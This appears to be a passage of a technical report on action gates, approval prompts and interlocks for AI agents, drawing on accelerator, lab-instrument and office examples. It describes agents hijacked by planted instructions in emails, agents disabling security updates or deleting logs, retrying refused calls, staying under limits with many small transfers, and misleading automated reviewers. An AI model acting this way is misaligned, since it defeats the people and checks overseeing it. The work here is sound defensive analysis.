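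The scan took about an hour and found no significant hysteresis, as the physicists had expected. Preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours, so the whole job took little more than an hour instead of half a working day. Hellert and colleagues describe the faster preparation as a gain of two orders of magnitude, which is about right if five hours became three minutes. The earlier Osprey paper puts the manual work at "a couple of hours", which would make the factor closer to 40 for the same three minutes.

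The experiment is weaker evidence about safety, because nothing went wrong to test the protections. The request was also mild, since the agent moved each device only within the range that device had covered in the previous three days.

### Four layers around a write

Hellert (2026), in *Safety Architectures for Agentic AI in High-Stakes Accelerator Control*, sets out four layers of protection for agents of this kind:

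1. The model writes code as text in an isolated environment and has no direct access to the control system.
2. A person approves the plan, the code or the individual write.
3. Every write passes through an interface that accepts only listed channels, values within set bounds and a limited rate of commands.
4. Scripts run in restricted environments, behind gateways that divide up the network.

Suppose the model writes a script that sets a magnet to 400 amperes instead of 40. The isolation in the first layer keeps the script from running immediately. If the operator misses the extra zero and the magnet's limit is 100 amperes, the third layer still rejects the value. But if the script sets the wrong magnet to a permitted 40 amperes, only the operator can catch the mistake. They have to do so by reading the code, because a scan like the one at the ALS sets each gap about 60 times and nobody would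 want to approve each setting separately.

Hellert calls the layers independent, but their independence depends on how a laboratory configures them. Osprey's documentation, in *Architecture Overview*, lists three checks on a write: a master switch that can block all writes, a database of limits for each channel, and human approval. Staff set all three in Osprey's configuration, so anyone who can edit it can weaken them together. The limits check covers commands that write directly to a channel but not scripts, so scripts depend on the checked interface in Hellert's third layer.

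The approval check has three settings: always ask a person, never ask, or let the language model, Claude, decide. The last setting is a poor safeguard if the same model wrote the request. In the 2025 version, operators could change the approval setting during a session by typing a short command. Turning approval off is a bypass, and like any other bypass it needs an owner and an expiry time. The ALS avoids these problems by requiring approval for all writes.

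### A fallible operator at the Advanced Photon Source

In September 2026, staff at Argonne's Advanced Photon Source (APS) published recommendations for running agents there in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*. The paper treats an agent as a fallible operator, not a safety controller. Human operators sometimes type the wrong number, so engineers limit what any command can do to the machine, and the paper applies the same reasoning to agents.

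The APS staff want limits on movement, speed and exposure in firmware or the control layer, where they apply to every command. A motor controller could then block a move that would drive a detector into a sample holder, whether the command came from an agent, an old script or a tired scientist.

*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a machine that follows this principle. The machine makes mirrors by depositing thin layers of material. Commands from the operator's panel and from the agent pass through the same interlocks, so any action they block from the panel, they also block from the agent. The developers have not tested this protection against deliberate attempts to break it. The interlocks also have no model of how the layers form, so an agent could make a useless mirror without exceeding any limit. The developers judge the mirrors separately,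 by measuring how well they reflect X-rays.

The APS staff also suggest a dedicated gateway between the agent's computer and EPICS, the control software. The gateway would expose a chosen list of channels, each read-only unless a particular task needed to write to it. Changing the agent's code could not lift the restriction, and a script that opened its own connection would still have to go through the gateway. The gateway would pass the test of independence described earlier, as long as the agent had no access to its settings and no other route into the control network.

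Proposals commonly start with read-only access. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant at CERN that would propose pre-approved commands only after a read-only trial. An operator would have to confirm each command.

A gateway does not stop two permitted programs from giving conflicting orders. An agent might be scanning a sample when a scientist at another screen moves it. The recommendations include a single lock that every program must hold before moving the instrument. The lock should be at the nearest point to the hardware that all the programs share, because a lock inside the agent's software can't stop other programs. An operator should be able to revoke the lock.

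### Refusing a write during a scan

Many APS beamlines already have something close to such a lock. They run experiments through the Bluesky Queue Server, a program that carries out one operation at a time. A small piece of software called BAIT MCP passes agents' requests to the server.

In BAIT MCP, a request to read a value runs in the background, so an agent can check a motor's position without disturbing a running scan. A request to change a value needs the single slot that scans also use. The Queue Server therefore refuses all changes while a scan is running, so nobody has to list which ones would be dangerous.

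The APS staff admit that the Queue Server can refuse only the operations that pass through it. A scientist who uses another EPICS program can still move a motor during a scan, so the protection works only if the Queue Server is the instrument's sole controller.

The other limit is that BAIT MCP has no human approval step. When no scan is running, a request to move a motor takes effect at once. The staff deliberately left approval to the agent's own software so that the operator sees every approval request in one place. They warn that software without an approval step will move hardware with no review. This design is sensible, but Khan's tests showed that approval steps in such software can let actions through without approval. For a movement that could destroy a detector, a second approval check outside the agent's software would be worth the inconvenience.

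### Agents on the whole accelerator

The APS also uses Osprey on the accelerator itself. A beamline is one instrument with its own queue, but the accelerator has a single control system with a few million channels, and every beamline depends on it. This leaves no natural boundary for dividing up the agent's access, so the staff restrict its writes to a list of allowed channels, with a limit for each. Most of the agent's work is read-only.

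So far the agent changes settings only in well-defined measurements. One of them measures beam quality in the injector, which prepares electrons for the ring. The agent chooses the configuration and starts the scan, but an existing program determines how the magnets move. The agent therefore has much less room for error than in the ALS experiment, where it wrote the scan itself.

Much of the benefit has come from diagnosis. For example, the agent looked for the source of a 60-hertz shake in the beam by triggering fast measurements and searching the results. It found a pattern common to one family of magnets. It also found one power supply that was much worse than the others, which staff now plan to inspect.

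Osprey does not yet arbitrate between agents that try to use the same part of the accelerator. The APS staff have not found this a problem because so few writes are allowed, but they expect to need arbitration as agents do more. Their recommendations are more convincing than a design on paper because they come from working systems. But the staff give no failure rates and report no tests in which an agent requested a dangerous action.

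### A token for one exact program

At Duke University, physicists use lasers to control a charged calcium atom trapped beside a charged calcium hydroxide molecule. Their AI agent writes its own control programs, whereas earlier agents in quantum laboratories mostly chose from routines that people had written. A list of approved commands would therefore be of little use. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges each program by what it would make the hardware do.

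The agent can reach the equipment only through a filter, which runs under its own restricted account. When the agent submits a program, the filter goes through these steps:

1. It scans the text for commands that could affect the host computer.
2. It runs the program on simulated devices on a separate computer, which produces a line-by-line record of every hardware operation.
3. It compares each frequency, amplitude, voltage and pulse in the record with the limits for that device.
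4. If everything is within limits, it issues a token for that exact call. The token works once.
5. If a value is too high or too low, it blocks the call. If it can't reach a verdict, it blocks the call and refers it to a person.

The token resembles the authorisation in Das's internet draft. If the agent changes the program after approval, the new version needs its own review.

The filter stores its approvals, so a program identical to one it has approved can get a new token without another simulation. If an operator later tightens a limit, the stored approvals remain valid until the operator cancels them by hand. Wang and colleagues accept this because repeating every simulation after each change would take too long. But a program that breaks the new limit could still run, so a stricter laboratory might prefer the delay.

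Some actions need a token from a person. One is switching off the radio-frequency field that holds the ions, because this loses all of them and someone then has to reload the trap. Using instruments that the simulator doesn't cover also needs a human token. A single human token can allow repeated use and stay valid across sessions, so a person may not approve each action separately.

The physicists keep two devices away from the agent altogether. One lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber, and the filter rejects any program that uses this device. The other is the oven that supplies atoms to the trap, which has its own power supply and no connection to the agent. The oven's protection is better, because it works even if the filter fails.

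The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, built a five-stage calibration from short prompts. In a harder task, cancelling magnetic noise from the power lines, it kept refining approaches that had stopped working until the physicists redirected it. The filter approved all 631 realistic calibration programs in a test set, so the rate of wrongful refusals for similar programs is probably below 0.5%. Wang and colleagues also attacked the filter and found that it enforced its limits on the operations it was designed to check, but had gaps that remain open.

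### What the simulation cannot check

The Duke filter checks whether a program stays within the hardware's limits, not whether the experiment makes sense. The simulator does not model how light affects an atom, so a program could use permitted laser settings in a meaningless order and still get a token. Running it would waste time but shouldn't damage anything, and the agent or the physicists may notice the problem in the data.

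Programs that react to measurements are a more serious difficulty. The simulated light detector always reports zero photons. If a program raises the laser power only when an ion glows, the simulation never reaches that command. Checking every branch quickly becomes impractical, since a program with n yes-or-no measurements can have

paths = 2ⁿ

which for 20 measurements is more than a million. The filter rejects programs that branch on a measurement in an obvious way, but some can escape this check. The Duke calibrations didn't need such branches, because their hardware operations were fixed before any measurement. Experiments that have to react within a run would need another kind of check.

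The simulator also leaves out some features of the real devices. Limits on single devices may not be enough, because several laser channels can each stay within bounds while together they put too much power into one beam. The operator has to anticipate that case and write a combined limit.

Wang and colleagues are not entirely clear about how their filter treats devices missing from the operator's list. They describe the filter as blocking a program that uses an unlisted device, but in their table of limitations they write that unlisted channels pass because they are out of scope. Anyone who copies the design should check whether their own version blocks unlisted devices before connecting it to real equipment.

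### A chemical plant with eleven interlocks

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested agents on a simulated plant that turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen. Ordinary controllers keep the temperatures, pressures and levels steady, and eleven interlocks take over when a value passes its limit. For instance, if the reactor pressure reaches 4.35 bar, an interlock cuts the feed, stops the heating, opens the vents and shuts down the plant.

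The agents work above both layers. They can change a controller's target within set limits, alter production or start a spare pump, but they can't change a trip level or override an interlock. The interlocks use the true state of the simulated plant, so a faulty sensor may give the agents and controllers wrong readings but can't affect the interlocks. This can't be guaranteed in a real plant. The model does include failures of the final element. For example, a fault may keep a vent valve from opening more than 20% when an interlock signals it to open fully.

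Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. Without agents, the plant stopped in 18 of them. They then tried four language models with five ways of checking a proposed action. The simplest checked only that the command was valid. The others added a second call to the same model as a judge; a simulation of the next 30 minutes; fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure; or those rules plus a simulation.

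| Model | Valid command only | Model as judge | Simulation | Fixed rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions after new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios. Every combination did better than no agent. Over all five rows, fixed rules had the fewest stops, 32 in 100 runs, and the model as judge had the most, 46. Nearly all the difference comes from the first and last rows. In the three middle rows, each method had either 20 or 21 stops in 60 runs, so extra checking made almost no difference to their total.

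Even Llama's improvement may not be due to the rules' rejections. With the rules in place, the model had to fill in a structured record for each action, which may have helped it choose a useful command. Without any extra check, it had done nothing after four simple pump failures.

A plant stop usually means an interlock worked as intended, so the results show how often agents kept the plant from needing its interlocks. Fewer stops save money and also improve safety, because an interlock that has to act less often has fewer chances to fail. But an agent can also make an interlock trip sooner. In one scenario, a drum of liquid was leaking and an unchecked agent lowered the target level, which drained the drum faster. The interlock tripped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with about 36 minutes without an agent. In four scenarios where the condenser lost its cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz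 found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within limits, so the sensible response was to call for help and let the plant shut down.

They ran each combination only once, so small differences may be due to chance. The simulation used for checking was an exact copy of the plant, which no real operator has. The trip levels and prices were assumptions, and the charge for each stop made up about 90% of the estimated loss without agents.

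The plant's clock also paused while the agents worked out each decision, which gave them an important advantage. In a plant that kept running, Mistral 7B with the simulation check would have answered too late after the fastest pump failure, which stopped the plant within about seven minutes. The monitoring software needed up to two minutes to detect such a fault, and the model took an average of 6 minutes 45 seconds per decision.

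### How the four gates compare

| System | What the gate controls | Where it sits | Who can change it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osprey at the ALS | Writes to accelerator settings | Between the agent and the control system | Staff who edit the configuration; operators can adjust approval | One full experiment on the working machine, with no dangerous request |
| APS recommendations | Instrument commands and control channels | Firmware, a proposed gateway and the Queue Server | Staff who maintain the control system | Agents in use at several instruments, but no failure rates |
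| Duke filter | Every tool call, including new programs | Between the agent and the control software | The operator who sets the limits | Use on one ion trap; no wrongful refusals in 631 test programs |
| OperAItor | Commands to a simulated plant | A check before each command, with interlocks below it | The programmers, but not the agents | 500 simulated runs, one for each combination |

The Duke operator writes the limits, issues the human tokens and decides when to cancel old approvals. No accelerator laboratory would give one person that much control over a personnel protection system (PPS). The arrangement is reasonable for a small experiment where the worst likely result is a damaged instrument, because the physicists often need to adjust their limits, but it would be unsuitable for a machine that could injure someone.

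### Protecting equipment and protecting people

The Duke filter is meant to protect only hardware. OperAItor's simulated plant has nobody in it, and Vyas and Mercangöz did not base its trip levels on a formal hazard study. In a real plant, the same interlocks might also protect workers, which would be another reason to keep the interlocks out of the agents' control.

The two X-ray sources have separate systems to protect people from radiation. Ritchie, Oldfather and Lindner describe one of them in *The Advanced Light Source (ALS) Radiation Safety System*. Staff built it to prevent accidental exposure, long before Osprey existed. The Osprey experiment acted on the machine through EPICS and did not act on the radiation interlocks.

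*Personnel Safety System for the beamlines at the Advanced Photon Source* describes two independent interlock chains that keep people out of an experimental station when there is dangerous radiation inside. EPICS can show the state of these chains but can't change it. *One-Way Data Transfer for PLC to VME Status Reporting* (Stein) describes an early link that carried status from the interlock controllers to EPICS, and slides from the Advanced Photon Source (2007) list the connection to both chains as read-only. An agent with every EPICS permission could therefore see that a door was open but could not make the interlock register it as closed.

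A different system protects people from the APS accelerator itself. According to *Access control and interlock system at the Advanced Photon Source*, it had redundant programmable controllers and a third chain of hardwired circuits. The laboratory later removed the third chain, according to a safety assessment from the Advanced Photon Source (2012). Without that backup, it is even more important that no agent can reach the controllers' programs.

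*Lightfall* (2026), which describes control software for beamlines, is unusually explicit about this division. Its agent runs inside the control application, so it would fail the test of independence. But the developers keep the agent and its tools outside the systems that protect equipment and people, and leave that protection to device controllers and separate hardware. They describe the software's permissions and logs as a way to reduce and trace mistakes, not as a primary safety mechanism.

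An AI agent that leaves the personnel interlocks untouched could still endanger people, because the interlocks depend on assumptions about the beam. An agent with write access to a bending magnet, for example, could repeat the 2012 mishap at Brookhaven.

This could become a practical concern at the APS, where staff suggest that beamline users might one day control some accelerator settings themselves, including small deliberate shifts in the beam's path. Before an agent gets access to such a setting, someone should work out where the beam could go at every permitted value and check that the shielding and radiation monitors cover all those places.

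## Which dangerous actions a gate can recognise

A door switch detects whether a door is open, regardless of who opened it or why. An action gate can be almost as dependable when it can recognise a dangerous tool call from a fact that doesn't depend on who made the call or why, but many dangerous calls can't be recognised this way.

### Three groups of action

| Group | Examples | What a gate can check | What it can't tell |
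|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable limits | Voltage, amount paid, rows deleted | Whether the number is within the limit | Whether the target is the right one |
| Recognisable types whose danger depends on context | Deploying code, ordering materials | The type of action, and any facts it can look up | Context that nobody has recorded |
| Harms that depend on meaning | Misleading advice, subtly faulty code | Where the text goes and whether it passes set tests | Whether it is true or correct |

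Of the checks a gate can make, a limit on a measurable quantity is most like a door switch. The filter at Duke compares voltages and laser settings with fixed bounds, and a cap on payments works the same way. To limit deletions, the gate can run them in a transaction, count the affected rows before committing, and roll back if there are too many. A payment cap would still allow a $40 payment to the wrong person.

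The second group is larger. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. Some deployed patches to live websites, moved containers of reactive chemicals or traded cryptocurrency, though Anthropic couldn't tell which were simulated. A gate can recognise such actions easily, but most of them are harmless. An order for fifty litres of solvent is routine for a factory but dangerous for a small storeroom with no ventilation. In Fokou's example, deleting a file matters little if the file is temporary and a lot if it holds a system's configuration.

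Engineers can often reduce an action's context to a yes-or-no question that a gate can answer by looking something up. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) described an AI assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, responded by advising people to review and approve what their agents do. A rule that an assistant may change only its own user's bookings would have been more reliable, because a gate could check whose booking it is without relying on a person to notice.

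OpenAI applies similar rules to its coding agent's network connections. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the agent can reach expected destinations, cannot reach blocked ones and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

Looking things up helps much less when the harm depends on meaning. An email telling a customer that cancellation is free looks the same to a gate whether or not the claim is true. For code, the gate can require a set of tests to pass, but the tests cover only the mistakes somebody thought of. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI agents quickly produce more code than people can check thoroughly. It recommends having a model review the code, but that review is a judgement and can be wrong.

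### Transfers below the limit

If a gate allows any payment up to $1,000, an agent can make thirty payments of $900 and spend $27,000 without breaking the rule. *AGATE* (2026), which describes a defence for agents, calls the deliberate version a compositional attack, in which each step can be legitimate but the order, the details and the authorisation make the combination harmful. An agent could also overspend this way without an attacker, for example by working through a duplicated list of invoices.

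A cumulative budget is a partial answer. The gate keeps a running total and admits a payment only if

payments released in the past 24 hours + new payment ≤ budget

A gate with a total budget of $5,000 would allow five $900 payments and refuse the sixth. The yearly dose limit for radiation workers also caps a total, because small doses add up.

The gate should keep one total for each bank account, because otherwise two agents would have two budgets. The total should cover a rolling 24 hours, because an agent with a calendar-day budget could spend all of it just before midnight and again just after. The gate also has to reserve the money before it releases a payment, or two simultaneous requests could both pass the check. Even then, the budget only caps the loss, and in this example $4,500 has gone before the gate refuses anything.

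### A permitted export, then a permitted deletion

Some dangerous combinations of actions have no total that a gate could limit. Suppose an agent is allowed to copy customer records to an outside analytics company and to delete old records from the main database. If it copies a set of old records and then deletes the originals, the analytics company has the only copy.

To catch this, the gate needs state tracking, a memory of earlier actions that its rules can refer to. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* works out which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program run. Such a monitor can use the program's whole history, but it can't see what comes next. Nothing bad has happened yet when the agent asks for the export. The gate therefore has to refuse the deletion, because its records show an export and no separate backup.

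Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a gate of this kind, called FORGE. It records every message, tool call and result, and links each one to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Labels such as "untrusted" and "sensitive" pass along the links. One of its rules is

deny = external email AND influenced by untrusted content AND influenced by sensitive data

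FORGE allows an email that depends only on a public document. It blocks the email if the agent has read both a secret file and an outside document, which could contain planted instructions. FORGE always makes the same decision when given the same record.

In one test, an agent had to summarise a document that contained such instructions. When its only safeguard was a prompt telling it not to leak data, the agent sent top-secret plans to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, it never sent them, and it still completed a harmless version of the task every time. On AgentDojo, a larger set of tasks, adding FORGE cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 14.1% to 0.9%.

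With FORGE, the agents completed fewer ordinary AgentDojo tasks, 62.5% instead of 83.7%. One likely reason is that FORGE treats each message as if it depended on everything in the model's history, so a harmless email can pick up both labels. In simulated airline customer service, however, FORGE raised the success rate from 74.7% to 81.5%, apparently because agents could correct their mistakes after a refusal.

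The guarantee holds only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action, records every relevant influence and has the right rules. If somebody exported the customer records last month with a different program, the gate has no record of the export, so it can't block the deletion on that basis.

### A guardrail that looks ahead

A fixed rule can also act too late. If a car is about to hit an obstacle, refusing the agent's next steering command doesn't help, because the car keeps moving. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues trained a guardrail called ReGuard to predict trouble and substitute a safer action.

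They start with a margin that measures the distance to failure. For a car, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the cost of the items in the cart. The value of a situation is then

V = the largest achievable value of (the smallest margin from now on)

where "achievable" covers every way the agent could act. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable whatever the agent does. ReGuard estimates a similar value for each proposed action and replaces the action if the estimate isn't positive. It is a small language model that learned these estimates by trial and error in simulation.

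Looking several steps ahead was important. Pandya and colleagues also trained a guardrail to judge only whether the next action would cause a crash, and it often detected the danger too late for recovery.

In simulated driving, ReGuard failed in 18.8% of runs when it chose every action. A version with direct access to the car's true position failed in 13.2%, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning failed in 59.4%. In the shopping test, the guardrail could remove up to five items to bring a cart's total below $50. It succeeded with seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o without special training.

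ReGuard also gave a simulated driver advice in sentences, and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. The researchers supplied the correct steering direction for that test, so ReGuard only had to decide when to give advice and how to phrase it.

ReGuard lacks the certainty of a fixed rule. It recognised the danger in only 56% of the actions that led to a failure its own recovery couldn't prevent. A rule that blocks checkout above $50 would never let an over-budget cart through, although the shopper might end up with no order. Training ReGuard also requires a simulator and a fixed definition of failure, and most office work has neither. Where both exist, it is better to use the learned guardrail to keep the agent away from the limit and a fixed rule to enforce that limit.

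### A hundred prompts a day

When a gate can't determine whether a call is safe, the usual fallback is to ask a person. How well this works depends on how rare dangerous calls are.

Suppose a company's agents make 2,000 calls a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous, which comes to one every five days. The gate flags 95% of the dangerous calls and 5% of the harmless ones:

harmless calls flagged = 0.05 × 1,999.8 ≈ 100 a day

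dangerous calls flagged = 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 a day

Reviewers therefore see about 100 prompts a day, and roughly one in 500 is for a dangerous call. A reviewer who approves every prompt without reading it will be right 99.8% of the time. Over a year, the gate misses three or four dangerous calls and flags about 69, and the reviewers decide whether the flagged ones go ahead.

### How people answer the prompts

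Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These figures don't prove that users are careless, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of the prompts in the example above. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely than permission prompts, though they may often reject a plan for reasons other than safety.

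A controlled test gives better evidence. A research firm working for Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, blocked 89% of the same commands.

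The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was promoting the classifier. But if the company's reviewers caught dangerous calls at the same rate, they would stop about 9 of the 69 flagged each year and approve the other 60. Together, the gate and the reviewers would stop 13% of all dangerous calls.

The testers also rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier wrongly let through. They would have rejected about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. So people and models can tend to make the same errors, much as pairs of models do.

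Many users stop approving each action as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rises to more than 40% after 750 sessions. Experienced users still pay attention, since they interrupt it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. But a deletion that takes one request finishes before a user can interrupt it.

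### What automated approvers miss

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer a mode in which a second model answers an agent's permission prompts. In Anthropic's version, a fast filter blocks 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower check of the blocked actions reduces that share to 0.4%. The slower check also clears some dangerous actions, which raises the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

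*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version of such a gate. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted environment and needed no review. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

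| Approver | Dangerous actions missed | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | 86% | One planted command in each of 1,053 sessions |
| Anthropic's classifier | 11% | The same planted commands |
| Anthropic's classifier | 17% | 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted |
| Anthropic's classifier, after improvements | 7% | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company |
| OpenAI's reviewer | 10% | Synthetic actions that went beyond what users wanted |

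The tests differ too much to rank the two companies. The 17% is the most realistic figure but comes from a small sample, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Consent depends on what the user meant, so a fixed rule can't always decide whether to allow an action, even one that is easy to recognise. Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations from the classifier so that they can't lead it to approve an action wrongly.

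An automated approver can refuse a call, because the refusal goes back to the agent, which tries something else. At Anthropic's rates of 0.4% for false refusals and 17% for missed dangerous calls, the company in the example would have about eight false refusals a day and would stop about 61 of its 73 dangerous calls a year. That is far better than tired reviewers would do, but the company couldn't accept the remaining 12 if any of them might destroy its only copy of something. Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead their own reviewer and don't expect systems of this kind to provide firm guarantees.

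### Who decides what needs approval

On 1 May 2026, the US cyber security agency CISA and its counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) states that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Trębacz and colleagues give a good reason for this: developers optimise the agent to finish its task, so it tends to treat an approval step as an obstacle.

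The guidance recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It also recommends requiring a person's approval before high-impact actions, such as resetting systems, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records.

A gate should always hold requests to delete logs until a person has reviewed them. In one of the guidance's scenarios, a malicious insider asks a software-updating agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to do both, so it deletes the logs and the evidence in them. Log deletion is easy to recognise, so the gate can hold the request without judging the insider's motive.

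For actions with moderate stakes, the guidance suggests approval by several agents. This is less convincing because the agents' errors may be correlated. An automated approver also fits awkwardly with the main recommendation, because the operator chooses the approver and its policy but the model decides case by case whether a person sees the request. Operators should set the list of high-impact actions in advance.

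### Denying a few actions outright

The simplest rule is a blanket denial, such as that an agent may never delete a live storage volume, whatever reason it gives. Engineers can test the rule in advance, and it stays just as strict after fifty prompts. False trips should be rare because an agent seldom has a good reason to delete a live volume, and when it does, a person can do it by hand.

Anthropic has a similar category, "hard denies", for actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to take such an action has to run the command personally or leave the automated mode. Running the command is safer, because leaving the mode also removes the check on every other action. Since a classifier can misread a command, a denial is stronger if the service enforces it and the agent has no credential for the action.

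The denial also has to cover the effect of a command, not just its name. An agent that can't delete logs might still be able to set them to expire after an hour.

Broad classification covers many more dangers, but it interrupts harmless work. Each false trip may take only a minute, yet a hundred a day give people a strong reason to remove the gate. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switch to unrestricted access or write rules that are far too broad. A sizeable minority at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which can do almost anything. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts turned off. The staff at Brookhaven who slammed a door because its switches kept tripping were responding to the same kind of nuisance.

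Bypassing can reverse the ranking of two gates. A gate that blocks 95% of the dangerous calls it checks stops only 71% of all dangerous calls if a quarter of them bypass it. A gate that blocks 80% but causes so few false trips that nobody bypasses it would stop more.

A company can combine the two approaches according to which actions it can undo. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, which would be 16 of the 2,000 daily calls in the example. The company could deny the worst kinds, ask a person about the other irreversible ones and leave the rest to a classifier, since a mistake on those would take an afternoon to repair. Many of the 16 would be ordinary emails to customers, so a person would need to check even fewer.

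Showing fewer prompts won't be enough, because Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. The prompt should also state what the gate has looked up, such as "live database, 2.1 million rows, no tested backup", not just the command.

### Harm that depends on meaning

An accelerator's door switch is a good model for gating an AI agent's actions when engineers can tie the danger to a recorded fact, such as an amount, an owner or a destination. The switch works for a beam because radiation harms people in the same way whatever the experiment is for. Advice and code can do harm through their meaning, which no sensor can detect directly.

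A gate can still limit how far such mistakes spread. It might release new code to 1% of customers first, or hold medical advice until a qualified person has read it. But if the code slightly overcharges those customers and passes every test, the gate will have no signal that should stop the release until someone checks a bill.

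## Accidental faults and deliberate opponents

Accelerator interlocks guard mainly against equipment failure and human error. SLAC's 1996 safety document also mentions tampering, which the laboratory discouraged with locked racks and armoured cables. But the document states that every entry door had an emergency mechanism, and that "a determined or untrained person could easily gain access" to the tunnel.

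This hardly matters while the beam is on, because forcing the door shuts the beam off. The PPS only has to keep people and beam apart, and it does so whether the person is a trespasser or a lost visitor. It gives much less protection against residual radiation, which remains after the beam shuts off. During long shutdowns, nobody was in the control room to notice the alarm from a forced door.

Switching something off can't make an intrusion into a company's data harmless, so an action gate has to keep intruders out, even determined ones.

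### Chance and search

Suppose an accelerator has 100 doors, each with a single-channel interlock that has a 0.44% chance of being broken, as in the earlier example. Someone who opens one door at random has a 0.44% chance of finding a broken interlock. The chance that at least one of the doors has a broken interlock is much higher:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.9956¹⁰⁰ ≈ 36%

Someone who could find the door with the broken interlock would therefore get past the interlocks more than a third of the time. The parts are as reliable as before, but the success rate is higher because the person chooses the door deliberately instead of at random.

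An accelerator makes this search very difficult because the first working interlock shuts off the beam and the latch keeps it off. An agent usually receives a refusal instead and can try again at once.

The company in the previous section had 73 dangerous calls a year. If its gate missed one dangerous call in 1,000, it would let one through about every 14 years. But if an agent kept trying variations of a single refused call, each with the same one-in-1,000 chance of getting through, it would have a 50% chance of success within about 700 tries. At one call every five seconds, that would take about an hour. If the gate suspended the agent after three refusals, the chance would be only 0.3%.

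Redundancy also gives less protection against a deliberate opponent, because someone who can alter one controller's program can often alter the other's in the same way. The share of failures that affects both channels, β, may then be close to 100%. An opponent can also search for an input that triggers a systematic fault.

An agent can search for ways around a safeguard without being hostile. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require restarts.

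### Instructions planted in text

An outsider can also steer an agent through text that it reads. An agent that answers customers' emails receives those emails in the same input as its instructions. The model cannot always tell the two apart, so it may follow an instruction contained in an email. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls this agent hijacking. Another common name is indirect prompt injection.

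The outsider can then use the agent's permissions. Security engineers call an agent in this position a "confused deputy", because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses. This lets the attacker change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because the trusted agent carried out every action.

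CAISI tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now several generations old. In simulated office tasks, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time.

CAISI also found that repeating attacks raised their average success rate across five harmful tasks from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost always have been enough, so the attacks must have failed fairly consistently on some tasks. Repetition helped the attackers less than the simple formula predicts, but adapting to the model helped them a great deal. A low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence of how often an opponent who adapts would succeed.

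Newer models also have this weakness. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) reports on a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents. They succeeded at least once against each of the 13 leading models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. Even a 0.5% rate means about one success in 200 attempts, and 200 emails might cost an outsider almost nothing to send.

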